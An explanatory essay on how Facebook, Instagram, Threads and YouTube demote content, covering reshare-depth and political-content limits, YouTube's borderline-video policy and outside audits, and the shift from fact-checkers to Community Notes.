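In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded division. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. That November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, a pattern that extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

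Political parties adapted too. One party in Poland told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to shift its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Their explanation fits the BuzzFeed finding, though politicians have an interest in blaming software for their own attacks.

Facebook's researchers traced much of the problem to reshares, where they found misinformation and violent content "inordinately prevalent". They were most concerned about deep reshares, which mostly reach people who don't know the original author. If Ana posts a rumor, her friend Ben reshares it, and his friend Carla reshares it from Ben, Carla's friends see it at a depth of two.

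Social Media Today quotes figures that Kantrowitz published from an internal study. People were four times as likely to see misinformation in a reshare of a reshare as in a typical photo or link on Facebook, and in India they were twenty times as likely to see it in deep reshares. Views after two reshares made up 38 percent of all views of link posts with misinformation and 65 percent for photos with misinformation, but only about 20 percent of views of content from Facebook pages. Reshare depth was therefore a useful signal, although most views of false links came after fewer than two reshares.

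Facebook also used reaction emojis as a signal. According to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, a researcher wrote in 2019 that shares and angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news and on health misinformation. Facebook cut the value of an angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and then to zero in September 2020. Before the last cut, staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

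### Three ways to slow a post

Facebook first reduced the weight that its ranking software gave to predicted onward sharing, which staff called "downstream MSI". When ranking a post for a user's feed, the software estimated both how that user would respond and how much commenting and resharing would follow further down the chain. A rumor that barely interested the user could therefore rank high because their friends were likely to argue about it. In early tests, giving this estimate less weight for health posts and "civic" posts (Facebook's word for politics and public affairs) helped limit the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020.

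This remedy depended on a classifier that could recognize a civic post, and the classifier missed a great deal in many of the countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked memo, a team working on violence in those countries proposed to test three measures that needed no such classifier:

- Reshare speed limit: slow down posts that are moving quickly along a chain of reshares.
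- Reshare depth demotion: reduce the distribution of posts that have passed through two or more reshares.
- Removal of downstream MSI for everything: stop using the prediction of onward sharing for any post, whatever its subject.

The test would run for a month on 4 percent of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. One percent would be a comparison group, and the other 3 percent would be split among the measures. The team planned to track misinformation, inflammatory posts, MSI and sessions.

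The team gave two reasons for not basing the measures on content. Fact-checkers and classifiers covered these countries poorly, and the measures were "more defensible" because they changed how posts spread "instead of making judgement calls on individual pieces of content". Cunningham describes the second motive largely from his own experience, while this is a written statement of it by Facebook's staff.

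The team wrote that all three measures had "proven effects" on misinformation, without giving percentages. It added that in crises like those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, such measures had the highest recall, meaning they caught the largest share of dangerous posts. A colleague asked whether the evidence on depth came only from the United States, and was told that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had found this effective against inflammatory content. Recall does not measure how many harmless posts the measures also demoted.

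In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg on extending the downstream change beyond civic and health posts and the few countries where Facebook already applied it. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she told colleagues afterward. He was open to a test, but Facebook would not launch the change if it reduced MSI by much. She gave engagement as the reason and did not mention a fear of looking partisan, so this episode supports the profit explanation better than Cunningham's double bind.

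Facebook also preferred not to discuss the demotions. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal notice on how open the company should be about demotions in at-risk countries, and summarizes its answer as "not very!"

### A neutral rule against an accurate one

A hypothetical example shows what a company gives up when it acts directly on a sharing pattern. Of 1,000 posts, 100 are false and 200 are deeply reshared. The company could demote all 200 deeply reshared posts, or it could train a classifier that uses reshare depth as one of many features and demote the 100 posts rated most likely to be false.

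| | Depth rule | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts demoted | 200 | 100 |
| False posts caught | 60 | 70 |
| False posts missed | 40 | 30 |
| Sound posts demoted | 140 | 30 |
| Share of demoted posts that are false | 30% | 70% |

Depth helps identify false posts here, since 30 percent of the deep reshares are false compared with 10 percent of all posts. But the depth rule demotes 140 of the 900 sound posts, about 16 percent, while the classifier demotes about 3 percent. The classifier does better on every row, which is why Cunningham finds the use of raw sharing patterns odd.

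A company might still choose the depth rule because it can call the rule neutral. When one of the 140 authors complains, the company can answer that it treats every post with two reshares alike. An author whose true post was demoted by the classifier has a stronger complaint, because the company has in effect called the post false. If 20 of those 30 authors turn out to be conservatives, somebody will send the list to Congress. The depth rule could affect the parties just as unequally if one party's supporters reshare more than the other's, but the company would not have judged what they wrote.

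The memo's practical reason can also favor the depth rule. Suppose the classifier works only in languages that account for half the posts, and that false posts are spread evenly across languages. It then demotes 50 posts, 35 false and 15 sound, while the depth rule still catches 60 false ones. Cunningham's puzzle therefore applies most strongly to the United States, where Facebook's classifiers and fact-checkers had better coverage. In Ethiopia, a crude rule may have been the best available.

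### Outside evidence on reshares

Outside researchers could later check the proxy in a joint project with Meta. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) examined about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. The researchers could reconstruct the reshare chains only for the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, of which fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 false. Compared with other posts with the same number of reshares, the false ones traveled along longer chains, with fewer reshares at each step.

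That supports demoting deep reshares. But false posts also spread more slowly than others, which counts against the speed limit, at least as a remedy for misinformation in the United States.

Reshare depth may have worked as a proxy for falsehood partly because of Facebook's other rules. The company cut the reach of pages and groups that repeatedly shared false posts, but not of ordinary users, who started 89 percent of the false reshare chains. González-Bailón and colleagues think this omission is why misinformation relied so heavily on sharing from person to person. If Facebook had applied the policy to ordinary users too, depth might have become a poorer guide to falsehood.

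The number of large misinformation chains fell by about 90 percent between July and the start of December 2020, while large political chains fell by about 70 percent and all large chains by about 30 percent. Facebook introduced many emergency measures around the election, including a "virality circuit breaker". It gave the outside researchers no further details when they asked, so nobody outside the company can say which measure had the largest effect.

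Another experiment in the project tested whether reshares change what people think. Andrew Guess of Princeton and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2023, and *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes it. Facebook showed an invitation to 14.6 million American adults, of whom 193,880, or 1.3 percent, agreed to take surveys and share data on their activity. For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers removed every reshared post from the feeds of a randomly chosen group and left a control group's feeds unchanged.

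The control group spent 73 percent more time on Facebook than the average American monthly user, and the group without reshares spent 64 percent more. Removing reshares therefore cut time on Facebook by about 5 percent (1.64/1.73 is 0.95). The group without reshares also saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources. Ideologically moderate sources rose from 22.6 to 26.2 percent of what they saw, while sources on their own political side fell from 53.7 to 51.1 percent and sources on the other side fell from 20.7 to 19.7 percent.

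The researchers found no significant effect on participants' polarization, trust in the media, belief in the election's legitimacy or support for political violence. In one version of the analysis, people whose feeds excluded reshares knew less about the news, probably because reshares also include reliable reporting. Guess told Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, that the team had found "limited evidence" of effects on politics off the platform.

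This result weakens the claim that reshares polarize the people who see them, at least over three months in the United States. The experiment doesn't test the complaint by Polish and Spanish parties that they had become harsher because everybody's feed rewarded harshness. Removing reshares for a small sample of Americans gives no party a reason to change its tone. Facebook was also suppressing misinformation for all its American users that fall, which left less for the experiment to remove. Michael Wagner, the professor the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

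### Politics as a category

After a mob attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Facebook shifted its focus from how posts spread to their subject matter. In February, Stepanov and Gupta announced in *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) that the company would temporarily show less political content to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States. They cited feedback from users who did not want politics to take over their feeds. They exempted official government agencies and health authorities, but not news publishers. Facebook told The Washington Times (2021) that it was demoting politics across the board to avoid affecting any single publisher.

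Limiting a whole category of content appeals to the company for the same reason as the depth rule. The company has to decide whether a post is political, but not whether it is false or extreme.

According to a later company figure, politics made up only about 3 percent of what Americans saw on Facebook, and ranking may already have been reducing that share. Cunningham cites a 2018 Facebook experiment in which a mostly chronological feed cut views of political posts by about 15 percent, so ranking was then increasing them. In the 2020 experiment, a chronological feed instead raised the political share of views on Facebook by 15 percent. The designs differed, since the 2018 feed kept some of Facebook's rules against harmful content, but this reversal is what one would expect if removing downstream MSI from civic posts between the two experiments had worked.

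In August 2021 Facebook began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares when it ranked political posts, and more to how likely users were to give negative feedback. Stepanov announced the change, a version of which Zuckerberg had declined to apply broadly 16 months earlier. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that the downsides of engagement now outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Stepanov and Gupta warned that publishers might lose traffic. The company, which renamed itself Meta that October, applied the change worldwide in July 2022. In surveys during the tests, users had said they saw less content they did not find valuable.

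In late 2021, Zuckerberg and Meta's board, tired of accusations of bias and censorship, chose the most drastic of several options and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics in the main feed as much as possible, The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023. Meta tested this in the United States and Canada.

Views of content from publishers that Facebook considered high quality, such as CNN and Fox News, fell more than views of content from outlets that users trusted less. According to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*, engagement with traditional outlets fell by 40 to 60 percent. Complaints about misinformation rose. In the first half of 2022, users gave less to charity through Facebook's fundraising tool, and they disliked the new feed. Zuckerberg ended the effort by the end of June 2022, before a planned wider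 launch.

A rule that treats all politics alike does not distinguish newspapers from rumor sites. Facebook could have used its private publisher scores to do so, but that would have required the judgment that the category rule was meant to avoid. This failure also complicates the company's argument that it was giving users what they wanted. Users had told Facebook in surveys that they were tired of political strife, but they did not want as little politics as possible. Meta's spokeswoman Dani Lever told The Washington Times (2023) that people wanted less politics while still being able to engage with it if they chose, and that the company had delivered this.

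In April 2023 Meta said it was further reducing the role of engagement in ranking political posts and relying more on predictions of whether users would call a post informative, meaningful or worth their time. It was also trying to avoid showing several political posts in a row.

### Instagram and Threads

In February 2024 Meta promised to extend the limits to Instagram and to Threads, its text-based competitor to X. *Meta would love to avoid politics, but politics won't go away* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the company did so in March. Neither service would recommend political posts from accounts a user did not follow, though users could turn these recommendations back on if they found the right setting. Most people leave defaults alone, as Meta's test of hidden like counts had shown, so the default largely determined whether users saw the recommendations. An article in The Conversation warned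 that the change could discourage creators from discussing politics at all.

Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, tried to measure the effect using about three months of statistics supplied by the owners of five Instagram accounts. The accounts often posted about politics, and each had more than 10,000 followers. Average reach per post fell each week by 6.5 percent of its first-week level, which Tech Policy Press reports as a 65 percent decline over the 11 weeks. Clanton (2024) describes the accounts as prominent and progressive in *Progressive Instagram accounts saw 65% less reach after Meta curbed political content*.

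Meta replied that other factors may have caused part of the decline. The study covered only five accounts and had no nonpolitical accounts for comparison, so it cannot separate the policy's effect from an ordinary slump in reach. A decline is what one would expect from the policy, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Campaigns could still buy an audience, an option that activist groups without an advertising budget lacked. The Sun Journal cited a forecast that political advertising on social media would grow from $324 million in 2020 to $605 million in 2024.

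### Reversal and recovery

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking program and phase political content back in on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. When Facebook introduced its political content setting in September 2024, users had to change the default to see more politics, but by May 2025 they had to change it to see less. Meta did not need to reassess any posts to make this change, because the limits had never depended on its opinion of individual posts.

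The best measurement of how much reach politicians lost and regained comes from Italy. *Meta's Political Content Reduction Policy and Italian Parliamentarians' Facebook Visibility* (Giglietto, 2026) analyzed more than 2.5 million posts from 2021 to 2025 by members of parliament, other prominent politicians and extremist accounts, looking for dates when average reach shifted abruptly. The limits began to take effect in Italy about ten months before the global launch that Meta announced for July 2022.

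Giglietto's *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, another version of the study, reports that average views per post for re-elected members of parliament fell from about 53,000 to 15,000, a decline of 72 percent. After the January 2025 reversal, their reach recovered to only 65 percent of the earlier level, or roughly 34,000 views. The policy did not necessarily cause the remaining 35 percent gap, because reach can change over four years for other reasons, such as changes in how many people use Facebook.

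Extremist accounts' reach per post fell only modestly, and they posted so much that their total weekly reach grew while the limits were in force. Mainstream politicians therefore lost visibility to accounts that Meta wanted to promote even less. This resembles what happened to CNN and Fox News in the North American test. Meta defended the limits as applying to everyone.

Media Operator's *Meta’s Content Policy Reversal Makes Almost No Difference for News Pubs* reports that publishers' Facebook traffic changed only slightly in January and February 2025, after the reversal. Two months may be too short for a change in ranking to take full effect. Meta may also still demote posts that link to other sites, which would limit publishers' traffic however much political content it allows in the feed.

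## YouTube and "borderline" content

Meta limited political posts whether they were accurate or false, while YouTube's method depends on a video's content. Since January 2019, YouTube has tried to stop recommending videos that come close to breaking its rules or that could mislead people in harmful ways, but it leaves them on the site. It calls the first group "borderline content", a term that describes how close a video comes to breaking a rule but not what is wrong with it.

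### The 2019 announcement

Critics had complained for about two years that YouTube's recommendation software led viewers toward misinformation and extreme videos. By 2016, recommendations accounted for 70 percent of the time people spent watching YouTube, according to Gillespie (2022) in *Do Not Recommend?*. Kelleher (2019) reports in *Up Next* that YouTube announced the change a day after BuzzFeed published an investigation of where the recommendations led.

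YouTube gave three examples of what it would recommend less: phony miracle cures for serious illnesses, claims that the Earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about events such as the September 11 attacks. It said the change would affect less than 1 percent of its content and would begin with a very small set of videos in the United States. People could still find the videos through search, and a channel's subscribers might still see them in their recommendations.

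Gillespie, who studies content moderation at Microsoft Research, points out that YouTube presented the change as a matter of quality. The announcement first describes clickbait and viewers who got endless cookie videos after watching one snickerdoodle recipe, then presents misinformation as the next part of the same work. In his view, this turns a question of public harm into one of customer satisfaction.

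### From raters' opinions to fewer recommendations

YouTube pays outside raters to judge a sample of videos. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (December 2019), each video receives up to nine opinions, and some subjects require certified experts, such as doctors for videos about medical treatments. *Moderating Borderline Content While Respecting Fundamental Values* (Macdonald and Vaughan, 2023) explains that raters consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, deceptive, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. Gillespie found that raters use the same public manual that Google, YouTube's owner, uses to assess search results, and that they may look things up before they decide.

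YouTube then trains a classifier on the raters' consensus to predict how they would rate other videos. YouTube says its models review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

The last step is to change the recommendations. Like X's software, YouTube's first gathers candidates for each viewer and then ranks them. Gillespie describes three ways to reduce a video's reach: leave it out of the candidates, rank it lower, or do either for only some viewers. Exclusion and a lower rank can have different effects. Suppose the software scores videos by expected viewing time and multiplies the score of borderline videos by 0.25. A flat-earth video with an expected 8 minutes scores 2 and drops below a cooking video that scores 3. For a devoted viewer who would probably watch 20 minutes of it, the flat-earth video scores 5 and still comes first. Excluding it from the candidates would keep it out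 of both viewers' recommendations.

Facebook seems to identify borderline posts differently from YouTube. According to Gillespie, Facebook reuses the classifiers that find posts to delete, so it might delete a post that scores 0.95 for hate speech and demote one that scores 0.80. A post demoted this way is close to breaking a rule. YouTube built a separate classifier, so a flat-earth video can score badly for accuracy without being close to deletion.

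YouTube delegates some judgment to raters, but less than Facebook did with its trust survey. Google wrote the raters' manual, and YouTube trains the model and decides how far to cut recommendations. In return, YouTube gets judges who follow written criteria and can check facts, whereas Facebook's survey respondents did neither.

### "Authoritative" sources

YouTube also promotes videos from sources it considers "authoritative". In 2017 it began to favor sources such as CNN, Fox News, The Guardian, India Today and Brazil's Jovem Pan in search results and recommendations on news. It relies on relevance, newness and popularity for music and entertainment, but says accuracy and authority matter much more than engagement for news, science and history. In late 2019, on average, 93 percent of the top ten results worldwide for "Brexit" came from channels it rated as highly authoritative. YouTube's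 *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) says that a person watching a borderline video may see more videos from authoritative sources suggested beside it.

The word "authoritative" partly describes a source's standing. Raters consider the reputation of the speaker and the channel, and whether the subject calls for expertise. But YouTube also makes a value judgment when it ranks one lawful news channel above another because it expects the first to be more accurate. YouTube did this openly, while Facebook kept its score for publishers secret. Still, YouTube did not publish each channel's score, so a small channel that ranked low could not see why.

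The word makes disputes easier to handle, because YouTube can defend a channel's reputation without vouching for each of its videos. But a channel with a good reputation can bring bad videos to a large audience.

### The 70 percent figure

In June 2019 YouTube reported that Americans were spending over 50 percent less time watching borderline videos and harmful misinformation that it had recommended. In December it reported a 70 percent drop. The December figure compares a 28-day average from September and October with January, when the policy began, and covers only recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the video's channel. YouTube attributed the drop to more than 30 separate changes.

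YouTube did not say how many hours of borderline videos people had been watching in January, only that such videos made up "a fraction of 1%" of viewing in the United States, less than meditation videos. Outside researchers found a boom in conspiracy videos at the end of 2018, so January may have been an unusually high starting point, and some of the fall in viewing might have happened anyway.

YouTube did not publish a list of the videos either, and Gillespie notes that outsiders can hardly confirm the fall when YouTube defines the category by what it manages to identify. If people watched 100,000 hours of harmful recommended videos in January and the classifier recognized 60,000 of them, a 70 percent cut would leave 18,000 of the recognized hours. The 40,000 hours the classifier missed would remain, so the total would be 58,000 hours, a real fall of 42 percent.

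The missing error rate also matters because borderline videos are rare. If 500 of every 100,000 videos are borderline, a classifier that catches 90 percent of them finds 450. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,500, it demotes 995 acceptable videos, more than twice as many. These rates are hypothetical, and YouTube may do much better, but a fall in watch time cannot show whether it does.

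### What outside audits found

*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) is the most detailed check of the policy. Chaslot, a former YouTube employee, had been one of the main critics of its recommendations. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, the researchers took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos YouTube suggested next. They analyzed more than 8 million recommendations. Their requests used an American IP address and had no viewing history.

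They trained a classifier on about 1,100 videos to recognize conspiracy theories from a video's title, description, transcript and comments. In a test on 340 new videos, 78 percent of those it flagged were conspiratorial, and it caught 86 percent of the conspiratorial ones.

At the peak in late 2018, almost 10 percent of recommendations were conspiratorial. By early June 2019 the share had briefly dropped to 3 percent, which fits YouTube's first announcement of progress. But when each recommendation is weighted by the popularity of the video it appeared beside, the share began to rise again after May, and by the end of the study conspiratorial recommendations were only 40 percent less common than when YouTube announced the policy. These results do not contradict YouTube's 70 percent figure, which measures watch time over a different period, but they suggest that YouTube chose a favorable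 moment to measure.

The researchers suggest three reasons for the rebound: creators may have worked out how to avoid the classifier, YouTube may have replaced manual work with less reliable automation, or it may have relaxed its criteria because users were unhappy or less engaged.

YouTube seems to have made most of its choices by channel. Ten channels that supplied over 20 percent of conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5 percent afterward, while the share from five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5 percent to 25 percent. Faddoul and colleagues suspect that YouTube had exempted some of these five, which would be a drawback of judging channels' reputations instead of their videos. But the 25 percent is probably too high, because their classifier made mistakes. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online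 Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) compared the classifier's results with videos from mainstream news channels and found 28 videos in both. Most were about UFOs, and some were ordinary reports.

The audit also found very few recommended videos about the three subjects YouTube had named in its announcement, and none promoting conspiracy theories about the coronavirus, though many existed on the site. YouTube continued to recommend videos about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in the US government. Faddoul and colleagues conclude that YouTube could recognize most conspiracy theories and that its policies mainly determined which ones it demoted.

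Buntain and colleagues asked whether the change also reduced sharing elsewhere. They counted links to YouTube in 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts from October 2018 to May 2019, and fitted this model:

ln(s + 1) = β₁ ln(v + 1) + β₂ ln(s′ + 1) + β₃T + β₄d

Here, s is the number of links to one group of videos on a given day, s′ is the number the day before, and v is the number of links to any YouTube video. T is 0 before the announcement and 1 after it, and d is the number of days since the announcement. A sudden jump would appear in β₃ and a gradual change in β₄.

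| Group of videos | Change after the announcement |
| --- | --- |
| 6,752 conspiracy videos identified by Faddoul and colleagues | About 0.7 percent fewer shares with each day, on both sites |
| Videos from 69 politically extreme "alternative" channels | About 0.3 percent fewer with each day, on both sites |
| All videos from 80 channels specializing in conspiracies | No change on Twitter, a jump of about 16 percent on Reddit |
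| Videos from 65 mainstream news channels | A gradual rise on both sites |

A fall of 0.7 percent a day would more than halve sharing in four months. But Faddoul and colleagues could list a video only if YouTube had recommended it often. Once the recommendations stopped, fewer new conspiracy videos could be listed, so shares of listed videos would fall even if people shared as many conspiracy videos as before. The result for the alternative channels is more convincing, because the researchers collected those videos directly from the channels. It also fits a report from Queensland University of Technology, in which these channels' share of recommendations dropped from 7.8 to 0.4 percent in February 2019.

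Buntain and colleagues offer two explanations for the increase on Reddit. The channels may have deleted their worst videos and made milder ones, or YouTube may have replaced the demoted videos in its recommendations with others from the same channels. They warn that they measured sharing, not viewing, and had to guess which videos YouTube had demoted.

### More recent audits

Two recent audits examine related recommendations but do not compare them before and after a policy change. *MythTriage* (2025) looked for myths about opioid addiction, a subject close to YouTube's own example of false cures. Among the first set of recommendations, 4.9 percent of videos supported a myth and 16.4 percent opposed one. Following the recommendations further led mostly to unrelated videos, and by the fifth step only 0.3 percent supported a myth. When a viewer kept choosing videos that supported myths, however,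 the share of recommendations that also supported one rose from 12.7 percent at the first step to 22.2 percent at the fifth. Faddoul and colleagues had found a similar pattern with conspiracy videos, though it weakened over their study.

Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation*, tested whether reading articles on other sites affects what YouTube recommends. They simulated 100 users, most of whom visited 20 news articles a day for five days. The recommended videos became slightly more similar in wording to known false claims (by 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1) in a browser that allowed tracking, but not in one that blocked it. The results are preliminary, and a video debunking a false claim would also be similar to it in wording.

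YouTube still listed reducing borderline content and raising authoritative sources among its commitments in 2025. It is harder to tell how strictly it applies either policy in late 2026. In an undated overview, YouTube repeats that borderline content makes up a fraction of 1 percent of viewing, but that figure is too imprecise to show whether the share has halved or doubled since 2019.

### Zuckerberg's argument about the line

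In a November 2018 note, included in a file released by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020), Zuckerberg explained why Facebook would limit the spread of borderline posts instead of changing its rules to delete them. He wrote that engagement rises as posts approach the limit "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed". He said this held for almost every category, including revealing photographs and insults that fell short of hate speech. A stricter rule would only move the point where engagement rises. Facebook would therefore show posts to fewer people the closer they came to the line, so that creators would gain nothing by approaching it.

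As a simple model of how this could work, suppose a post's closeness to the line is x, from 0 to 1, and its engagement is 1 + 2x. A creator who wants the most engagement will choose x just under 1 and get almost 3. If Facebook multiplies the post's reach by (1 − x), engagement becomes (1 + 2x)(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.25. With a harsher penalty of (1 − x)², the best choice is x = 0.

Deleting everything above 0.8 instead would push creators to just under 0.8. Whether that helps depends on why people engage. If they like extreme posts, a stricter rule improves things by leaving them with milder ones. If they are drawn to posts because they are nearly forbidden, interest will rise just as much near the new line, and only a penalty removes the incentive. Zuckerberg asserted the second explanation, but his evidence was a reference to company research and a drawn curve. Gillespie remarks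 that Zuckerberg's graphs look mathematical but are not, and that they make demand for illicit content seem like a fact of nature rather than something Facebook is responsible for.

Unlike Zuckerberg, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's product chief, denied that extreme content drives more engagement. Facebook and YouTube thus adopted much the same policy despite opposite accounts of what users do. The finding that some conspiracy channels may have toned down their videos fits Zuckerberg's view of creators, but it does not show why audiences watch.

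Facebook was more specific about what it demotes. In 2021 it published its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, which Gillespie (2022), in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, summarizes in three groups:

- Posts that users say they dislike, such as clickbait, contest giveaways and links to deceptive sites.
- Low-quality or inaccurate posts, such as misinformation, copied material and news of unclear origin.
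- Posts close to breaking any of Facebook's Community Standards.

The first group is based on what users want, as Facebook's surveys were. The second is openly based on judgments of quality. Meta justifies the third by saying that borderline posts are "sensationalist or provocative" and can lower the quality of discussion, so its reasons go beyond how close a post comes to breaking a rule.

### Whether being close to a limit is a reason

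Macdonald and Vaughan, legal scholars at Swansea University, object to judging posts by how close they come to breaking the rules. On a road with a limit of 50 kilometers an hour, a driver doing 49 has done nothing wrong. A company that demotes a post within its rules must have some other reason, and they argue that companies have struggled to say what it is. Mohan described borderline videos as ones "that we don't necessarily want to recommend to people", but that description doesn't explain why.

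Gillespie reaches a similar conclusion by examining the word "borderline". The word implies that all behavior falls on a single line from acceptable to unacceptable, which makes demotion look like a natural extension of the rules. He argues that demotion lets companies act without writing an explicit policy, even against posts that staff "know" are bad but cannot define. This is useful when a movement such as QAnon keeps changing its language. People who worked at the platforms also told him that demotion is politically safer than deletion, because conservatives protest loudly when their posts disappear. His evidence comes from more than one company and supports Cunningham's account of companies that want to avoid responsibility for judging content.

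The speed-limit comparison is imperfect because a radar gun measures speed well, while a reviewer often cannot tell whether a post breaks a rule. Zuckerberg admitted that Facebook's reviewers were wrong in more than one case in ten. If a post has a 60 percent chance of being hate speech, deleting it has a 40 percent chance of being unfair to the author, and promoting it normally has a 60 percent chance of spreading hate speech. Demotion is a sensible compromise while the doubt lasts. This argument supports Facebook's demotion of posts that its removal classifiers score highly, but not YouTube's demotion of flat-earth videos as "borderline", since YouTube has no doubt that they are allowed.

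Zuckerberg's point about incentives is a better reason for demoting posts that clearly comply with the rules, because it concerns how creators behave as a group, not whether one author is at fault. Macdonald and Vaughan would still ask a company to show that its aim is legitimate and that no milder measure would achieve it. They propose a complete list of borderline types, each with its own definition, and an independently supervised procedure for adding to it. Facebook's guidelines do some of this, but Facebook alone decided what to include.

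Companies and some scholars reply that demotion restricts speech less than removal. The researcher Renée DiResta wrote in 2018 that "free speech does not mean free reach", and the legal scholar Evelyn Douek has observed that demotion does not directly stop anyone from speaking. Buntain and colleagues add that when YouTube deleted *Plandemic*, a film of false claims about the coronavirus, in May 2020, people reposted it for weeks and moved to BitChute, a site with looser rules. Deletion also supported the film's story of a silenced whistleblower. Demotion might have avoided this, although nobody can know how far the film would have spread if YouTube had left it up.

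In the journal version of their paper, Macdonald and Vaughan answer that removing a video and demoting it differ only in degree, and the US Supreme Court has said the same of banning speech and burdening it. Demotion can greatly reduce a video's audience on YouTube. If a video gets 70 percent of its viewing from recommendations and loses 70 percent of that, its total viewing falls by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Its maker may not realize why, because a demoted video, unlike a deleted one, still looks normal. Whether platforms must tell such people is now a question of European law.

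The reply is right that a company should usually prefer demotion to deletion, because anyone with a link can still watch the video and a mistake does less damage. But this only helps a company choose a penalty, and the critics object to how companies choose the videos. YouTube has clearer standards than the word "borderline" suggests. It has a public manual, and its raters already ask whether a video is false and could hurt someone. YouTube could give those reasons when it demotes a video promoting a fake cancer cure, and viewers could then dispute the raters' judgment.

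## From fact-checkers to Community Notes

YouTube's raters follow a manual that Google wrote, while Facebook gave outsiders more say in deciding whether a story is true. Starting in 2016, it acted on the verdicts of independent fact-checking organizations. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, dropped them in the United States in favor of volunteers who write and rate short corrections, a method that X had developed.

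### What a "false" rating did

Facebook started its fact-checking program after an outcry over hoaxes that spread before the 2016 election, such as a story that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* describes how it worked. A classifier estimated how likely a fact-checker would be to rate a post false, based on signs such as comments from people who didn't believe it or a page's record of sharing false news. Facebook used these estimates to choose which posts to send to its fact-checking partners. If they rated a post false, Facebook demoted it and showed their reporting with it.

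Similar rules still apply outside the United States. According to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Meta may demote posts that fact-checkers rate "false", "altered" or "partly false", stop recommending them and refuse to run them as advertisements. Authors can appeal. Fact-checkers do not rate opinions or politicians' statements, so Meta avoids the ratings most likely to cause it trouble.

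Using outside fact-checkers allowed Facebook to say that someone else had called a story false. But Facebook still chose which posts to send them and how far to demote those posts. It also sometimes demoted posts before any fact-checker had examined them. In August 2024 Zuckerberg told Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, that Meta would stop doing this. He also said he regretted that the company had temporarily demoted stories about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter.

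In March 2020, Facebook showed warnings about Covid-19 misinformation on 40 million posts, and it said that 95 percent of people who saw warning labels did not go on to view the post. Its analyses found that its classifiers could cut the reach of hoaxes by more than 90 percent. But such a program can only affect the posts it catches, and the Oversight Board has found that fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues.

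### Penalties for repeat offenders

Facebook also demoted all content from pages, websites and, later, groups that repeatedly shared false stories. A staff member told a journalist that two strikes within 90 days could trigger the penalty. *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites*, a study in the Harvard Misinformation Review, tested the policy from outside the company.

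The researchers had no list of offenders, so they identified them in two ways. First, they searched for groups whose administrators had posted Facebook's notice of reduced distribution, and compared engagement per post in the 30 days before and after the notice. Engagement fell by a median of 16 percent. Second, they took links that one of Facebook's fact-checking partners had rated false and found 138 public groups that had shared them repeatedly in 2021. When a group had shared at least two such links in the previous 90 days, its engagement per post was a median of 31 percent lower than at other times. Using the same method, they found that engagement per article fell by a median of 41 percent for 275 websites and 47 percent for another 168 with smaller audiences.

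The study has no comparison group, and fact-checkers may check a false story when interest in it is at its peak, so engagement might have fallen anyway. But earlier research found that engagement with offending pages dropped by about half, with no such drop among groups in 2019 and 2020, before Facebook enforced the policy against them, so the penalty is the more likely cause.

The researchers found no lasting fall in total engagement. The offending groups' daily total showed no trend during 2021. The websites' total rose until mid-2020 and then declined, but so did sharing of the same sites on Twitter, which had no partnership with fact-checkers. Totals are a rough test, because groups were under penalty at different times and nobody knows how much engagement they would have drawn without the policy. Still, the notices do not seem to have changed how groups posted. The median group went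 from 14.4 posts a day to 11.9, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 10 percent of its links led to low-credibility sites both before and after.

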